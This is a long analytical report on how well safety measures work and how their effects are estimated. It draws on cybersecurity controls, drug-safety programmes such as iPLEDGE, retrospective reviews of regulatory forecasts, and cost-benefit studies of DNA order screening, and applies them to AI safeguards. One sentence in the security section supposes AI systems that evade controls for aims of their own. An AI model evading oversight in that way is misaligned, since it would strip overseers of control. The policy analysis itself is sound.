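A test can exaggerate a control's effect if the attacks in it are easier to stop than real ones. Woods and Seymour describe a study of Cyber Essentials, a British scheme of basic precautions, in which researchers drew 200 software flaws at random and checked them against four imaginary companies. The precautions fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of the flaws that affected the companies. Real attackers use only about 5% of known flaws, and presumably prefer the ones that still work against ordinary precautions.

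Controls also tend to stop fewer attacks when attackers put in more effort. A Google study cited by Meyer and colleagues found that extra login checks stopped 100% of automated attacks, 96% of bulk phishing and 76% of targeted attacks. The share that gets through can also grow as attackers learn. Microsoft found that the share of compromised accounts without multi-factor login fell from 99.9% in 2019 to 99.2% in 2022. Most of that change may reflect wider use of multi-factor login, which grew more than fivefold, so it is at most weak evidence that attackers are getting better at bypassing it.

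Comparisons between firms can also make a control look effective when it has only moved attacks elsewhere. Suppose criminals carry out 100 successful attacks a year, split equally between two groups of firms. One group adopts a control, and the criminals move 20 of their attacks to the other group. The protected firms now suffer 30 attacks and the unprotected ones 70, so the control appears to cut the risk by 57%, although the total is still 100. The control benefits the firms that adopt it, but it does not help a regulator who wants fewer attacks overall.

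### What carries over to AI

These figures are only a starting point for estimating the effect of an AI safeguard, but they give a rough sense of scale and help to catch implausible estimates. A strong technical barrier can stop 76% to 99% of attempts on the route it guards. For a whole organisation, the observed reductions mostly run from about 10% to 65%, and confounding probably inflates many of them. Training that people can ignore achieves a reduction of about 10% or none. Anyone who expects one AI safeguard to remove 90% of the total risk from misuse should therefore be able to explain why it would do so much better than most security controls have.

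AI safeguards will probably also show a gap between being installed and working, because that gap comes more from organisations than from the technology. Anthropic's biological-weapon filters did not run on contractors' conversations for almost a year, the same weakness as a login rule that exempts some accounts. An estimator should ask what share of models, users and older versions a safeguard covers, and whether anyone checks. If an attacker needs only one way in, covering the last 5% can reduce risk more than improving the filter on the other 95%.

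Other features of the security record apply poorly to AI. About one firm in ten in Marsh McLennan's data had an incident within a year, which gave analysts enough cases to compare firms. Most of these incidents were presumably ordinary losses, and a control that prevents those may do little against the rare attacker who could cause a catastrophe. A software fix can also remove a known flaw completely, while training an AI model to refuse dangerous requests usually just makes a harmful answer less likely. Finally, the attackers in these studies were people, so the record provides no evidence about AI systems that evade controls for aims of their own.

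Another problem is that the claims behind the 2023 ratios date from before criminals had capable AI. Woods and Seymour note that none of the controls they reviewed would stop a faked video of a company's chief executive, but that hardening and quick fixes have been useful for decades.

The hardest figure to borrow is the effect on society as a whole, because comparisons between firms or accounts don't allow for displacement.

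## What drug-safety programmes have achieved in practice

Companies mostly choose their own security controls, whereas many AI safety measures would be conditions that a regulator sets before a product goes on sale. Drug regulators have long set such conditions. When a drug is useful but can cause serious harm, they may approve it only if the manufacturer runs a programme to limit the harm. They have to judge in advance that the programme will keep the risk acceptable. Although they have since learned a lot about what manufacturers did under these programmes, they have learned little about whether fewer patients came to harm.

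### What the programmes require

A 2007 law lets the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) require a "risk evaluation and mitigation strategy" for a drug. Toyserkani, Huynh and Morrato (2020) explain in *Adaptation for Regulatory Application* that most of the early programmes only gave out information, such as leaflets for patients and letters to doctors. Most current ones go further. They may require doctors and pharmacists to train and become certified, allow only certain clinics to give the drug, require a test result before each prescription, or enter patients in a registry. According to *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs*, 63 drugs or drug classes had a programme in May 2023, and 59 of those included at least one of these stronger requirements.

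European regulators use the term "risk minimisation measures". *Tracking a Medicine's Regulatory Risk Management Commitments Provides Better Transparency and Oversight* describes routine measures, such as the label and the patient leaflet, and additional ones, from educational material to controlled distribution.

### What the evaluations counted

The FDA approved 199 drug-safety programmes between 2008 and 2011, and 99 were still in force in 2012. In 2013 the inspector general of the US health department published a critical review, *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data To Determine Whether Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies...*, which examined manufacturers' assessments of 49 programmes. Nearly half of the assessments left out information that the FDA had requested but had no power to demand. The FDA judged that seven of the 49 programmes met all of their goals.

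The figure of seven out of 49 doesn't show that the other 42 programmes failed to protect patients. Almost every programme aims to inform doctors about the risk, so a programme could miss a goal because too few doctors knew the facts, even if no patient was harmed. It could also meet every goal without preventing any harm. According to the inspector general, the more basic problem was that the FDA had no reliable way to tell whether the programmes worked. As of 2015, the FDA had not published data showing that its strictest programmes made patients safer.

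Toyserkani, Huynh and Morrato classified the 540 indicators that manufacturers had to report under the assessment plans for 18 drug-safety programmes approved between 2014 and 2018.

| What the indicator tracks | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the programme | 315 | 58% | Date the programme's website went live |
| Reaching doctors, pharmacies and patients | 112 | 21% | Number and location of training sessions |
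| Knowledge and safe use | 72 | 13% | Patients' knowledge of the risks |
| Health outcomes | 30 | 6% | Adverse events |
| Continued participation | 8 | 1% | Number of clinics that re-enrol |
| Unclear | 3 | 1% | |

Evaluators distinguish process measures, which track whether people carried out a programme and changed their behaviour, from outcome measures, which track the harm itself. The 18 programmes had only 30 outcome indicators between them, an average of fewer than two each. A low share of outcome measures isn't necessarily a problem, because one good count of birth defects with a comparison would be more useful than 50 process measures about a website. But a count of harms without a comparison doesn't show what the programme changed.

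European evaluations look more encouraging if inconclusive studies are left out. *Review of studies evaluating effectiveness of risk minimisation measures*, by Grupstra, Goedecke and colleagues, covers 94 studies that the European Medicines Agency assessed between 2016 and 2021. Nearly 40% reached no conclusion. Of the rest, 80% found the measures effective, or roughly half of all the studies.

That 80% would be a poor base rate for AI safety measures. About two-thirds of the studies were designed to measure health professionals' awareness, knowledge and behaviour, and three-quarters collected data at only one point in time. A survey that finds most doctors aware of a risk can presumably count as a success, even if they knew about it before the programme. Evaluations of any kind also used to be rare. *A review of studies evaluating the effectiveness of risk minimisation measures* (Vora, Artime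 and colleagues, 2018) found only 19 evaluations among 872 records in the European register of studies on approved drugs.

In its 2013 *Background Materials for REMS Standardization and Evaluation Public Meeting*, the FDA gave several reasons for measuring processes instead of outcomes. The harms are often rare, few patients may take the drug, and other things, such as media coverage of the risk, happen at the same time as the programme. There are also usually no data from before the programme. Similarly, if a company adds a safeguard to an AI model on the day of release, the model has no earlier record without it.

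Process measures can also look good while the process is failing. A US programme for the opioid fentanyl relied on drug makers to certify and monitor doctors. According to the Lown Institute's *It's time to wake up from the REMS cycle*, the makers had documentation that some doctors prescribed the drug inappropriately, but revoked no certificates. One maker, Insys, encouraged the inappropriate prescribing it was supposed to report. The number of certified doctors would not have shown any of this. An AI rule that relied on developers to vet their own paying customers could easily fail in the same way.

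### Isotretinoin, before and after

Isotretinoin is an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. Since it went on sale in the US in 1982, the FDA has overseen a series of programmes to prevent pregnancy during treatment, so isotretinoin is one of the few cases with data on harm.

Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, ran its own programme, which recorded a pregnancy test each time a pharmacy dispensed isotretinoin. *A risk management program aimed at preventing fetal exposure to isotretinoin* (2006) reports that testing rates rose but the rate of fetal exposure among patients taking the drug did not fall. It was 0.21% before the programme and 0.23% after, a difference well within chance, so the number of tests alone would have made the programme look successful.

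The most common reason for exposure was that patients didn't use two methods of contraception. Requiring a negative pregnancy test stops a woman who is already pregnant from collecting more of the drug, but it doesn't prevent a pregnancy that begins the following week. *REMS Logic Model* (Toyserkani, Robottom and Morrato, 2025) proposes a framework for designing and assessing programmes using a logic model, which sets out how each activity should lead to the intended outcome. A logic model for the Kaiser programme might have shown that testing did little to address the most common cause of exposure.

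In 2006 a stricter national programme for isotretinoin, iPLEDGE, replaced an earlier one, SMART. *What Is the Best Approach to Reducing Birth Defects Associated with Isotretinoin?* describes how iPLEDGE made every patient, prescriber, pharmacist and wholesaler register in one database. Women who could become pregnant needed two negative pregnancy tests before starting the drug and another each month, and had to name the two forms of contraception they would use.

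Shin, Cheetham and colleagues (2011), in *The impact of the iPLEDGE program on isotretinoin fetal exposure*, compared the two programmes among 8,344 women at Kaiser. Fetal exposures fell from 3.11 to 2.67 per 1,000 courses of treatment, a relative reduction of 14%, or about one exposure averted for every 2,300 courses. Their statistical model estimated a 24% reduction, with a 95% confidence interval from a 64% reduction to a 61% increase.

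The interval is so wide because there were only 29 exposures in 9,912 courses. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true reduction of a quarter, a study would need about 70,000 courses under each programme. So the result is not evidence that iPLEDGE added nothing, although the earlier Kaiser result makes a very large benefit less likely. (Secondary accounts can also get such results wrong. *Isotretinoin; A review on the Utilization Pattern in Pregnancy* cites the study as showing a significant decrease, which is the opposite of what Shin and colleagues concluded.)

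The comparison also uses SMART as its baseline rather than no programme, so even a perfect study of this kind would show only what iPLEDGE added. The patients may have changed too. The same review of isotretinoin use reports that prescriptions fell after iPLEDGE began, while contraceptive use rose slightly at first and then showed no lasting change. If the women who stopped getting the drug were the ones most likely to become pregnant, the exposure rate would fall even if nobody took more care. Fewer prescriptions would also reduce the total number of exposures even if the rate stayed the same, but some patients would miss out on an effective treatment.

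Comparisons with other women suggest a much larger benefit. In American insurance records, women on isotretinoin become pregnant about a quarter as often as similar women on two acne antibiotics that carry only a label warning. But women who hope to have a baby have good reason to avoid isotretinoin, so the difference reflects who takes the drug as well as the programme's effect. In IPMG's *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)* (2023), the manufacturers set the programme's pregnancy rates beside the general US rate of 45 unintended pregnancies per 1,000 women, but acknowledge that direct comparisons are not possible.

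Canada's programme is voluntary. *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability* summarises a study of 59,271 Canadian women who took 102,308 courses of isotretinoin. Depending on how the researchers defined a pregnancy, between 186 and 367 women became pregnant during treatment, or 1.8 to 3.6 per 1,000 courses. The American figure under iPLEDGE, which is compulsory, is 2.67, near the middle of that range. This is only weak evidence that making a programme compulsory adds little, because the two studies counted pregnancies differently and the countries differ in many other ways.

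### The antidepressant warning

A warning is easy to issue, but it can scare people away from a treatment that would have helped them. In October 2004 the FDA put its most serious type of warning on antidepressants for children and adolescents. The agency had pooled short-term trials and found that suicidal thoughts or behaviour were 1.95 times as common among young people on antidepressants as among those on a placebo (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.98). *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians* reports that the FDA extended the warning to adults under 25 in 2007.

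Prominent American psychiatrists and mental health organisations argued that the warning increased youth suicide because doctors prescribed fewer antidepressants and more young people went without treatment for depression. The best-known study on this side, by Gibbons and colleagues, linked a 22% fall in prescriptions of the most common type of antidepressant to a rise in youth suicide. In the subtitle of *The FDA “Black Box” Warning on Antidepressant Suicide Risk in Young Adults*, Fornaro, Anastasia and colleagues (2019) ask whether the warning has done more harm than good.

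Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020), in *Duty to Warn*, defend the warning by citing the placebo-controlled trials behind it, and criticise the research that attributes suicides to it. They argue that one study, which reported no increase in suicidality among young people in trials of the antidepressant fluoxetine, probably used an invalid measure of suicidality. *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians* also rejects the claim that the warning led to suicides, and calls the link that Gibbons and colleagues drew incorrect.

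The two sides are partly answering different questions. The trials are good evidence that the drugs raise the risk of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in the short term. The effect of the warning depends on how many young people stopped or never started treatment, what they did instead, and whether antidepressants prevent suicides over a longer period than the trials covered. If the drugs save lives overall, a fall in prescriptions could lead to more deaths even though the warning was accurate. If they don't, the fall is unlikely to have caused more suicides, unless the warning also kept people away from other kinds of care.

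National suicide trends are weak evidence of a warning's effect. Suicide rates change for many reasons, and a study of whole populations can't show whether the young people who died had gone without treatment. A warning issued in October can also explain little of a rise in suicides over that calendar year, unless earlier publicity had changed what doctors did.

According to the FDA, European regulators have proposed that evaluators track unintended outcomes as well as intended ones. An estimate for an AI safety measure should also include both. Suppose a chatbot would contribute to 100 serious harms a year without a stricter filter. If the filter prevents 20 of them but turns away people in distress, five of whom then come to serious harm, the net reduction is 15%. Counting only the conversations the filter blocked would miss those five cases.

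### Designs that measure harm better

An interrupted time series uses many measurements before and after a measure starts, instead of one average for each period. The analyst fits a line to the earlier data, extends it, and looks at how far the later data depart from it. A common version is:

Yₜ = a + b·t + c·Dₜ + d·(t − T)·Dₜ + error

Here Yₜ is the number of harms in month t, T is the month the measure starts, and Dₜ is 0 before that month and 1 from then on. The first two terms describe the trend before the measure. The value c is the immediate change in the number of harms when the measure starts, and d is the change in slope afterwards.

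Suppose harms fall by two a month, from 100 in the first month to 78 in the twelfth. A measure introduced in month 13 has no effect, so harms keep falling at the same rate, from 76 to 54 over the second year. The monthly average falls from 89 to 65, and a simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly suggest that the measure reduced harms by 27%. A time-series analysis, which compares the second year with the earlier trend, would correctly show no effect. If harms in the second year were instead ten a month below the earlier trend, the true reduction would be 15%, but the simple comparison would give 38%.

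This design still assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else changed at the same time. It also needs a clear starting date. *Effectiveness of risk minimization measures for the use of cilostazol* examined new restrictions on a circulation drug in four European countries and judged them effective, partly because use of the drug fell markedly. But in some of the countries, use had begun to fall while regulators were still reviewing the drug. Doctors may have reacted to news of the review, which would make the early fall part of the measure's effect, or they may have been moving away from the drug anyway. A second series from a country without the measure can help separate these explanations.

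Introducing a safeguard in stages creates a comparison group during the launch. An AI company with 1,000 business customers could switch on a new safeguard for 100 of them each month, in random order. Each month, it could compare the customers who have the safeguard with those still waiting. A newly discovered trick for getting past the company's other defences would affect both groups, so it wouldn't distort the comparison as it would a before-and-after study. Every customer would get the safeguard within ten months, which may be easier to accept than leaving some without it indefinitely. As in comparisons between firms, attackers who move to the unprotected accounts would still make the safeguard seem more effective than it is.

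Researchers can sometimes run a randomised trial even when everyone has to receive the measure. US patients who use mifepristone for an abortion have to sign an agreement form that explains the drug. RAPS's *Mifepristone study highlights need for more transparency, data collection* describes a trial in which some patients took a knowledge test before reading and signing the form, and others took it afterwards. The two groups were equally knowledgeable, so the form apparently taught them little. The trial had a target of 637 participants, according to a registry record that Syfrah reproduces. It measured knowledge rather than harm and covered only one part of the drug's safety programme, but it isolated the effect of that part without withholding the form from anyone.

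Evaluators should also define the outcome before they see the data. In the Canadian isotretinoin study, one definition of pregnancy gave twice as many cases as another, so someone who chose the definition afterwards could make a programme look much better or worse. The evaluator of an AI measure could publish in advance what counts as an incident and how large a fall in incidents would count as success. For catastrophes that are too rare to count, evaluators may have to count smaller incidents instead, though that only helps if the measure affects both in similar ways.

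The FDA has recently been loosening some programmes, which gives researchers another chance to measure their effects. In 2023, outside advisers to the FDA voted to relax parts of iPLEDGE while repeatedly citing a lack of data, as MDedge reported. The FDA approved changes on 9 February 2026, to take effect 180 days later, according to its page on iPLEDGE. The changes let patients take later pregnancy tests at home if their prescriber agrees, and remove the 19-day wait to try again for those who miss the seven-day window to collect a prescription, as Contemporary OB/GYN (2026) explains. Researchers could look for a change in pregnancies after August 2026. Home testing will be harder to study, because the FDA had already been enforcing the testing rules less strictly since October 2023.

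In November 2026 the FDA also told the makers of thalidomide and two related cancer drugs to make their safety programmes less burdensome. According to OncLive's *FDA Requires REMS Modifications to Ease Burden for IMiDs in Multiple Myeloma* (2026), patients will no longer fill in a survey before treatment, and some will be able to test for pregnancy at home, though still as often as before. The old rules stay in force until the FDA approves the new ones, so evaluators still have time to choose an outcome to measure and record a baseline. Even then, they may see too few pregnancies to detect a difference, because most people with multiple myeloma, the cancer these drugs treat, are past childbearing age.

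## How regulators forecast benefits, and how the forecasts turned out

US agencies usually have to publish a forecast of a rule's costs and benefits when they propose it. Presidential orders have required this since 1981, according to *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021). An agency therefore has to estimate how much harm a rule will prevent before anyone has to follow it, as an AI regulator would. Researchers have compared some of these forecasts, mostly for pollution rules, with what happened.

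### How an agency builds up a forecast

Suppose an agency wants to limit each of 100 factories to releasing 20 tonnes of a toxic gas a year. These figures are invented. An impact assessment breaks the benefit into parts that analysts can estimate separately.

| Part of the estimate | Question | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | How much would each factory release without the rule? | 40 tonnes a year |
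| Compliance | How many factories will meet the limit? | 80 of 100 |
| Exposure | How many people breathe the gas? | 30,000 near each factory |
| Effect per unit | How much does one tonne raise each person's risk of dying? | 1 in 3 million |
| Value | How much is it worth to prevent one death? | $10 million |

Eighty factories each cut 20 tonnes, for a total of 1,600 tonnes. Each tonne released near 30,000 people causes 0.01 deaths on average, so the rule prevents 16 deaths a year, a benefit worth $160 million. If avoiding a tonne costs $20,000, the rule costs $32 million and produces $5 in benefits for every $1 spent.

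Suppose the analyst makes two ordinary mistakes. The first is to use today's emissions of 50 tonnes per factory as the baseline, although cleaner equipment would have reduced them to 40 even without the rule. The second is to assume that every factory complies. The analyst then forecasts that the rule will cut emissions by 3,000 tonnes and prevent 30 deaths, with benefits of $300 million, nearly twice the true figure. But the forecast cost also rises, to $60 million, so the rule still appears to return $5 for every $1, and checking only the ratio would not reveal the error.

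Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, lists three things an agency has to estimate about firms: what they are doing now, what they will do in response to the rule, and what they would have done without it. An agency could in principle find out what firms are doing now, but it rarely knows precisely. The other two are hypothetical when the agency makes its forecast.

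The result can also depend on how many people are exposed to the pollution, which a forecast that counts only tonnes emitted would miss. One study that Morgenstern summarises looked at the US acid rain programme, which let power plants trade permits to emit sulphur dioxide. It estimated that trading increased the health damage from emissions in 2002 by several billion dollars, because permits moved from plants in the west to plants in the more crowded east.

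### How the forecasts compared with the outcomes

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared the forecast and actual costs of 25 environmental and workplace-safety rules. The total cost forecast was too high for 12 rules and too low for six.

Agencies often overestimated total costs because the rule cut less pollution than they had forecast, as in the factory example, so these overestimates don't necessarily mean that regulation is cheaper than expected. For rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the workplace-safety agency, forecasts of the cost per unit of pollution or risk removed were too high about as often as they were too low. Because the reductions were often smaller than forecast, Harrington and colleagues suspected that the forecasts of benefits were too high as well.

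Rules that use economic incentives, such as tradable permits, were an exception. Agencies and industry both consistently overestimated the cost per unit of these rules. Early industry estimates for cutting sulphur dioxide were as high as $1,500 a ton, but permits were selling for about $150 a ton when Harrington and colleagues wrote.

Harrington and colleagues inferred the error in benefits from the error in quantities. Morgenstern's later review includes direct comparisons. It covers nine case studies organised by Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, with 34 comparisons of forecasts and outcomes across 24 rules. Morgenstern found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits.

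Some individual forecasts were much less accurate than that average suggests, and a single rule sometimes had both good and bad ones. One of the case studies compared paper mills that had to follow a rule on toxic releases with mills that did not. Chloroform releases fell almost exactly as much as the EPA had forecast. Releases of benzene and similar chemicals fell by about half as much as forecast, and some of those reductions could have been due to chance. The EPA had also forecast a fall in fine particles, but the researchers found no significant change.

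Costs can also turn out far higher than forecast. In 2013 and again in 2014, the credits that fuel companies traded to comply with a rule requiring more biofuel sold for as much as 1,400% above the EPA's cost estimate. Speculation probably explains some of this, but average prices were also well above the estimate. The EPA had not allowed for delays in developing advanced biofuels.

### Why the forecasts missed

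Fraas and colleagues reviewed 28 published studies of 13 EPA rules to find the causes of these errors. For nearly 70% of the rules, firms complied in ways substantially different from what the EPA had expected. Other common causes were wrong baselines, unforeseen technologies, and reliance on engineering models, which can describe what a typical plant could do but can't predict what its managers will choose.

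Fraas and colleagues studied costs rather than benefits, but several of the same errors would distort estimates of both. For example, if a state passes its own limit while a federal agency is still drafting one, the federal rule will have less effect. Rules often take years to write, and the baseline can change in that time.

Unexpected methods of compliance may matter even more for AI. Suppose a regulator requires developers to prevent their models from helping anyone build a weapon, and assumes that they will add filters. Some might instead sell only to customers whose identity they have checked, or withdraw a model from the market. These responses could prevent much more harm than the filters or much less, and the regulator could not predict which by testing the filters.

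Choosing between options adds another error, even if no one has skewed the estimates. Harrington and colleagues describe the problem in public building projects. Planners choose the components that look cheapest, which tend to be the ones with underestimated costs, so the finished project costs more than planned. The same should happen with benefits. Suppose five safety measures would each prevent 100 harms a year, and each estimate is equally likely to be 20 too high or 20 too low. A regulator who picks the measure with the highest estimate will expect it to prevent about 119 harms on average, because at least one of the five estimates is almost certain to be too high, but it will prevent only 100. The bias grows with the number of options and the uncertainty of the estimates, both of which are high in AI policy.

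Even a rule's actual effect has to be estimated, because it depends on what firms would have done without the rule. Morgenstern calls estimating this the hardest part of evaluating a rule afterward. Firms that the rule doesn't cover can serve as a comparison, but if they win customers from regulated rivals and pollute more as a result, the rule will look more effective than it was. A security control will look too effective for the same reason if it moves attacks to the firms used as a comparison.

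### Which rules get a second look

Very few rules have had their forecasts compared in detail with the outcomes, and those rules were not chosen at random. Harrington and colleagues point out that agencies have no duty to check their own forecasts and little reason to volunteer, since the results could embarrass them. Independent researchers have therefore made most of the comparisons, and they study rules for which data are available. Fraas and colleagues found that most studies of costs cover power plants, because government agencies collect detailed records from them. Some of the power-plant rules also used tradable permits, and agencies overestimated the cost per unit most consistently for rules of that type.

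Resources for the Future tried to avoid this problem by studying whole classes of rules, such as every limit on toxic air pollution under one section of a law, but the data were not good enough. Instead, it held two competitions for research proposals, one for its own staff and one for outsiders, and later added a ninth study that was already under way. The judges looked for originality and scientific merit, criteria that may favour rules with surprising results. Morgenstern quotes an earlier warning that academics may choose regulations "where there is likely to be a publishable finding".

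The reviews also overlap. Fraas and colleagues describe a 2005 review by the White House budget office that covered 18 EPA rules but drew on only three studies, including the one by Harrington and colleagues. Several reviews that find high cost estimates are weaker evidence than they appear because they partly count the same rules.

The sample is also small. If agencies were equally likely to overestimate and underestimate costs, at least 12 forecasts in a random sample of 18 wrong ones would be too high about 12% of the time. The split that Harrington and colleagues found is suggestive, but it would be weak evidence of a general bias even if the sample had been random.

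### Do agencies inflate the benefits?

Fraas and colleagues cite the economist Robert Hahn's argument that agency officials may want a rule to look as worthwhile as possible, so they choose assumptions that raise the estimated benefits or lower the estimated costs. Harrington and colleagues describe a study of rail projects in eight US cities, where local officials "grossly" overestimated passenger numbers and underestimated costs. Federal subsidies favoured large projects, so the officials gained from optimistic forecasts.

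Many environmentalists believe the opposite, that agencies overestimate the costs of rules and underestimate their benefits. An agency may choose cautious assumptions to protect a rule from being overturned in court or to avoid a fight with industry. Industry will also complain about a cost estimate that is too low, but has little reason to correct one that is too high.

Morgenstern found a slight tendency for agencies to overstate both the benefits and the costs of their rules. This could happen if agencies mostly overestimate how much difference a rule will make. The pattern fits honest mistakes about baselines and compliance better than advocacy, because an agency that wanted to make its rules look good would overstate benefits and understate costs. Advocacy is still possible, since an agency could inflate its benefit estimates while pressure from industry kept its cost estimates high.

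The researchers have ties to the EPA. The agency helped fund the work of Harrington and colleagues, Morgenstern was on leave from it at the time, and two of the three people who wrote the 2021 review are EPA economists. They did find errors in the agency's forecasts, so there is no sign that they were protecting it, but more studies by outsiders would help.

There is too little evidence to justify cutting every official forecast by a standard percentage. Checking what a forecast assumes about compliance and about what people would have done anyway is more useful, because errors in these assumptions can nearly double the estimated benefit, as they did in the factory example. The rail projects are also a reason to take extra care when the forecaster stands to gain. An AI company that estimates how well its own safeguards work in order to win permission to release a model is in much the same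 position as the officials who wanted a railway.

### Two assessments of DNA screening

Most of the rules in these reviews deal with harms that happen every year, so an agency can count illnesses or tonnes. The method is much less certain when the harm is a catastrophe that may never happen. Two recent assessments of DNA order screening show how analysts try to apply it anyway.

Laboratories routinely order custom DNA from commercial suppliers for work on vaccines, medicines and crops. Someone could also order genetic material from a dangerous virus. Many suppliers already screen orders voluntarily, checking whether the sequence is dangerous and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. AI tools are making genetic sequences easier to design, so the point where a design becomes physical material has become a popular place for a safeguard.

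In December 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a cost-benefit analysis of mandatory screening of DNA orders in the UK. It estimated that screening orders longer than 50 base pairs, the units of DNA length, would yield about £3.50 of security benefits for every £1 spent, as Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) report in *Competitive Compliance*. The benefits come from making pandemics, toxin releases and other biological incidents less likely.

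Hovde and colleagues argue for mandatory screening in the United States and expect broadly similar results there, partly because few factors in the model are specific to the UK. They give the ratio without the probability of an attack or the reduction from screening used to calculate it. A ratio of 3.5 could come from a fairly likely disaster that screening rarely prevents or from a very unlikely one that it nearly always prevents, and the two cases call for different follow-up research. A reader who doubts one of the inputs also needs its value to work out how much the result would change.

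The study has not yet led the British government to make screening mandatory. In February 2026 a minister told Parliament that the Centre had presented its findings to the science department, which was still monitoring its 2024 voluntary guidance, according to Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026). In August the government was planning tighter controls on the use of AI in gene production, according to Berita Harian's *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* (2026).

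### Where the European estimate gets its numbers

The research organisation RAND Europe adapted the Centre's model for the EU, with new evidence and European market data. Its *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) compares current practice with three policies over ten years: voluntary guidance, mandatory screening only for EU-funded research, and mandatory screening for everyone.

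The model covers several kinds of biological event, but most of the benefit comes from preventing pandemics on the scale of COVID-19. For these, the calculation is:

annual benefit = chance of a pandemic × chance that it starts with a DNA order in the EU × share of such events that the policy prevents × harm to the EU

The main inputs come from very different kinds of evidence.

| Input | Value | Source |
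|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of a human-caused pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 | 1% in 2027, rising as the DNA market grows | A survey of experts, which gave 1.5% |
| Harm to the EU from such a pandemic | €12 trillion to €28 trillion | The cost of COVID-19 |
| Share of attacks that mandatory screening prevents | 35%, with a range of 23% to 49% | A model of how attackers behave, with assumptions from published research and interviews |
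| Fall in DNA orders placed in the EU because of mandatory screening | 0.6% | Interviews and predicted costs |

RAND's 1% comes from a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which also asked experts how much screening would help. The experts' figure was 1.5%, and RAND rounded it down, which makes its estimate of the benefits more cautious. But the experts were considering the AI of the time, so 1% could be too low if better AI has since made an attack more likely.

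The 35% estimate is less well supported. It depends on how many attackers would know about screening and how they would respond, and hardly anyone has data on either. RAND interviewed three DNA suppliers, one laboratory user and one biosecurity expert, and held background talks with European Commission officials. The interviewees could tell RAND a lot about costs and working practices, but presumably much less about how terrorists choose between plans. The range of 23% to 49% shows how the result varies within RAND's assumptions, so the true figure could lie outside it if those assumptions are wrong.

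Attacks account for only about half of the risk in the model, and accidents for the rest. About half of the accidental risk comes from laboratories with permission to handle dangerous pathogens. Screening doesn't reduce this part, because suppliers would still fill those laboratories' orders. For accidents, the reduction is:

share of unscreened orders that the policy brings under screening × effectiveness of screening × share of accidents in laboratories without permission

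To illustrate the method with invented figures, suppose suppliers now screen half of all orders and a rule would raise this to 90%. The rule would reach 80% of the orders that currently go unscreened. If screening catches 90% of dangerous orders, and half of accidents happen in laboratories without permission, the rule would prevent 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 36%, of accidents. Screening that caught every dangerous order would raise the share prevented only to 40%.

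### How the three policies compare

Here are RAND's average annual results over the ten years. The ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of its simulations.

| | Voluntary guidance | Condition of EU funding | Mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks prevented | 1% | 6% | 35% |
| Benefit from fewer attacks | €75 million | €370 million | €2.3 billion |
| Benefit from fewer accidents | €100 million | €550 million | €1.8 billion |
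| Cost | €38 million | €140 million | €660 million |
| Net benefit | €140 million | €780 million | €3.5 billion |
| Range of net benefit | −€40 million to €720 million | −€70 million to €3.3 billion | −€400 million to €14 billion |
| Benefit per €1 of cost | €5 | €7 | €6 |

RAND's summary gives the average annual net benefit of mandatory screening as €4.6 billion, but this is the figure for 2036, the last year in the model. Benefits are largest in that year because the modeled DNA market grows by 10% to 20% a year. The average over ten years is €3.5 billion, about a quarter less.

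Making screening a condition of EU funding gives the best return per euro, but mandatory screening has by far the largest net benefit. Moving from the funding condition to a mandatory rule costs another €520 million a year and adds about €3.2 billion in benefits, so each extra euro still returns about €6. A regulator with a fixed safety budget might care most about the return per euro, while one that can adopt any worthwhile rule should use the net benefit.

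RAND estimates that mandatory screening would prevent nearly six times as many attacks as the funding condition, partly because it would cover many more orders. RAND also assumes that the benefits rise faster than coverage, because wide coverage deters some people from attempting an attack. That is plausible, but it makes the estimated advantage of the mandatory rule depend heavily on guesses about deterrence.

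Mandatory screening could also lead suppliers to apply the same checks to customers outside Europe. RAND estimates that this would raise the annual benefit to the EU by about half, from €4.1 billion to €6.1 billion. It presents the larger figure as a scenario, not a forecast, and leaves it out of the main results, which is sensible because the responses of other countries and companies are hard to predict.

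### How the result changes with the inputs

RAND ran the calculation 1,000 times, each time drawing a value for each of more than 200 uncertain inputs. The costs exceeded the benefits in about 7% of the runs, usually those with a low probability of a pandemic.

The probability has a very lopsided distribution, apparently with a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 1.5%. If so, half of the draws are below about 0.56%, and a few high draws pull up the average. The expected benefit is therefore larger than the benefit in a typical run. Using the average is correct for someone who wants to minimise expected harm, but much of the case for screening then depends on the possibility that the risk is several per cent a year.

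The benefits are almost proportional to this probability. The table shows approximately how the return on mandatory screening changes with the chance of a pandemic and the share of attacks prevented. It scales RAND's ten-year averages and leaves the costs and the reduction in accidents unchanged.

| Annual chance of a pandemic | 35% of attacks prevented | 17.5% prevented | None prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
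| 1% | €6.20 per €1 | €4.50 per €1 | €2.70 per €1 |
| 0.5% | €3.10 per €1 | €2.20 per €1 | €1.40 per €1 |
| 0.25% | €1.60 per €1 | €1.10 per €1 | €0.70 per €1 |

If the figures for accidents are about right, screening would pay for itself at RAND's central probability even if it never stopped an attack. Those figures deserve as much scrutiny as the 35%, because a better estimate of how often DNA orders lead to accidents could change the result just as much. Public debate about screening tends to focus on terrorism instead.

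RAND also calculates how far some inputs could change before the costs of mandatory screening exceeded its benefits in 2036. The annual chance of a pandemic would have to be below 0.06%, compliance below 20%, or the share of research that stops or leaves the EU above 11%. The first figure looks too low. If the benefits were proportional to the chance of a pandemic, they would fall below the costs at about 0.18%. Benefits from preventing smaller incidents could explain part of the gap. Even with a threshold of 0.18%, RAND's 1% estimate would have to be more than five times too high for the costs to exceed the benefits. An error of that size is possible for an event this rare.

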